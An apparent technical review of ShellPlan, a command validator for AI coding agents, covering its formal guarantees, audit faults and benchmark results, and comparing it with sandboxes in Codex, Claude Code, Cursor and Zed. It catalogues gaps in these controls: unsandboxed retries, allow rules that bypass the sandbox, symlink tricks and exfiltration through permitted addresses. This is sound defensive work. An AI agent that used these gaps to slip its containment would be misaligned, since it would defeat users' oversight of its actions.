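By the *single interpretation* theorem, if ShellPlan escalates a command, it starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its redirection targets. If it admits the command, every process it starts directly is either part of the approved plan or one of its own fixed queries to `sed` and git. It never passes any part of the text to a shell. The proof starts with the simplest plans, then covers plans that contain smaller ones.

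The *effect containment* theorem concerns what the programs do, and applies only when every program in the plan has a specification. It limits the files written to approved redirection targets, temporary files from `sort` and updates to git's index. It also rules out additional programs, except helpers that the user's own trusted settings call for. This theorem needs two assumptions:

- **A trusted base.** The inherited environment variables, and the settings and programs outside the project, are trustworthy. An attacker controls only the project's files and other text that the agent reads.
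- **Accurate specifications.** Each program behaves as its specification describes.

Effect containment doesn't cover `npm` or programs without a specification, such as `pytest`, `make` and `tar`. A policy can still permit them, and ShellPlan will start them with exactly the argv it approved, but neither theorem limits what `pytest` does once it is running. The theorems also don't rule out a permitted program reading a private file, or prove that a plan gives the same result as bash.

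The paper only sketches its proofs. Li plans to release the full proofs and the code after publication and the end of a 90-day disclosure period, which began on 22 November 2026. Until then, other researchers can't check whether the code matches the model, and developers can't use the code in products.

Li's own audits show why the match needs checking. The first two rounds found 33 faults, 14 of them security faults. After repairs, none of the 21 harmful test commands in the third round succeeded under a read-only policy. That round still found one weakness. When the policy permits writing in the project, an unusual arrangement of symbolic links could hide git's files from the check.

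### Results on ordinary commands

Li measured how much ordinary work ShellPlan lets through:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Read-only commands escalated | 12 of 161 (7.5%) |
| Other commands wrongly allowed | 0 of 316 |
| Read-only steps admitted in sessions on SWE-bench Verified | 343 of 456 (75.2%) |
| Read-only steps admitted in OpenHands sessions | 0 of 108 |
| Commands admitted from NL2Bash | 434 of 1,523 (28.5%) |

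No existing product came close to ShellPlan on both of the first two measures. But the test favoured ShellPlan, because the policy mainly permitted programs for which ShellPlan has specifications.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for agents to fix, is a better guide to daily use. ShellPlan admitted slightly more of the agents' steps on it than Codex, which admitted 73.0%. ShellPlan admitted none of the OpenHands commands because they all began with `cd`, which it doesn't support. Li proposes adding it.

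NL2Bash pairs English requests with bash commands. Its low figure measures how much of the bash language and how many programs ShellPlan covers. Li didn't limit this set to read-only commands, so some of the refusals were correct under the policy.

Li then had ten models attempt ten harmless tasks each. Six tasks were ordinary development work, and the other four explicitly asked for syntax that ShellPlan doesn't support. Nobody was available to approve commands, so an escalated command failed and the agent had to find another way. Some counts below are differences between Li's published totals.

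| Models | Kind of task | Completed without a validator | Completed with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | Ordinary | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Six frontier models | Unsupported syntax | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | Ordinary | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Four smaller models | Unsupported syntax | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The smaller models completed 18 of 40 tasks, down from 33. Eleven of the 15 lost tasks called for unsupported syntax, so the overall drop overstates the effect on ordinary work. The frontier models usually rewrote the command or used another tool. A strict subset therefore does little to hinder a capable model, at least on six short tasks, but a weaker model may give up or repeat the same mistake.

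ShellPlan's checks add little delay, taking a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task, compared with about six seconds for a language model that judged each command. In 90 attempts at harmful tasks, none succeeded with ShellPlan, compared with six with the language model and 62 with no protection.

### The price of a second shell

ShellPlan has to reproduce bash's behaviour for every command it admits, or the agent gets wrong results. On SWE-bench Verified, Li compared it with bash 5.2 in 343 cases, and the results matched exactly every time. (The number equals that of the admitted steps by coincidence.)

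On the 434 commands from NL2Bash, 407 matched exactly and one was a genuine mismatch. Five more stopped with a refusal partway through. Most of the remaining comparisons were inconclusive, for example because the output was too long. The mismatch concerns a substitution inside a pipeline:

`echo salt | echo "item=$(cat)"`

In bash, `cat` reads `salt` from the pipe, and the line prints `item=salt`. ShellPlan gives the nested command empty input, so it prints `item=`. The other known mismatch is trivial. If the inherited directory name begins with two slashes, `pwd` prints only one of them. Neither mismatch runs an unapproved program, but the first gives the agent a wrong answer without an error message. A wrong exit status could also make ShellPlan take a different branch of `&&` or `||`, though it has checked the commands on both.

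Developers would have to maintain the executor as well as the specifications. New options only cause escalations, but if an existing option changes meaning, the specification becomes wrong without warning.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a general reason to hesitate: "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself." Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up, while a network filter it had written itself failed. ShellPlan is new code in the most exposed position, and the 14 security faults found in its early audits fit that pattern.

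An experimental OpenAI tool removes the double reading by using a modified bash as the only interpreter of the command. Each time this bash is about to start a program, it sends a request to a server, which applies the user's Codex rules to decide whether the program may run. The server can therefore check the actual arguments after expansion. But earlier commands on the line have already run by then, and `echo salt > list.txt` writes a file without starting any program, so the tool also needs the sandbox in which it runs bash.

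Strands Shell goes further than ShellPlan by reimplementing the programs too. According to Strands Agents, its versions of `grep`, `sed`, `find` and dozens of other commands run inside the agent's own process and can reach only the files and network addresses the developer has listed. This is attractive for processing text, but developers can't easily rewrite every compiler and test runner a project needs.

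Jing's gate can accept a structured request instead of a command string, so it has no shell text to parse. Each approval produces a single-use credential tied to the full argv and the specific files involved. If the request changes after approval, the credential no longer matches it.

### Keeping bash and adding a sandbox

A sandbox limits the harm from misreadings but doesn't prevent them. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) passes the model's text straight to bash after a simple filter for a few destructive patterns. Linux then confines writes to one working directory and removes network access. This approach needs neither a grammar nor specifications for individual programs, and the agent can use all of bash.

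Several companies now prefer this approach. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox rather than a very detailed allowlist because broad entries gave the agent more power than users wanted. Zed turned its sandbox on by default in version 1.14 and argues that command rules can't enforce the same limits, since an agent can reach the same program in many ways. Pydantic describes the command allowlist in its agent framework as a guardrail against accidents and recommends operating-system isolation for untrusted work.

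A sandbox's main advantage is that it covers exactly the effects that ShellPlan's theorems leave out:

| Situation | ShellPlan | Bash in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| The validator misreads the command | Only the approved plan runs | Bash's version runs, within the sandbox's limits |
| The user has approved `npm test` | Nothing limits what the tests do | The limits cover the tests and everything they start |
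| A command would overwrite a project file | Can refuse, depending on the program and the file | Permits it wherever the project is writable |
| The command contains a loop | Escalates | Runs it |

Li's tests support the third row. When set to permit writing in the project, Codex's sandbox protected git's own files in all eight cases and, as designed, allowed all 20 changes to ordinary files. ShellPlan, with writing permitted, also protected git's files but allowed only two of the 20 changes, or four under broader rules.

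Sandboxes also have gaps. By default, Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code lets commands read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords or keys. It doesn't run on native Windows, and some tools, such as `docker`, don't work inside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Data can leave through a permitted network address, and code that an agent writes into the project may run later in the user's ordinary terminal. Zed also faced the timing problem that ShellPlan addresses when it opens files, because an approved directory can become a link before the sandbox starts.

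The most serious gap is that products let commands that fail in the sandbox run outside it. Allow rules in OpenAI's Codex take matching commands out of the sandbox. Anthropic's default settings let Claude Code retry a failed command unsandboxed, and a matching allow rule approves the retry without a prompt. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends precise rules such as `cargo test` over broad ones such as `python`. A stronger remedy is to keep approval and confinement separate, as ShellPlan does by never changing the sandbox's settings. Anthropic's first version of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, ran the whole agent in a virtual machine, where no component could grant an exception.

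For a coding agent, a sandbox is the better first step because it also confines tests and builds, which make up much of the agent's work. Direct execution is most useful for commands that run outside the sandbox, where nothing else would limit the damage from a misread command. The two could also be combined, but Li's trial inside Codex doesn't show how well that would work, because ShellPlan ran as a low-privilege user outside Codex's sandbox.
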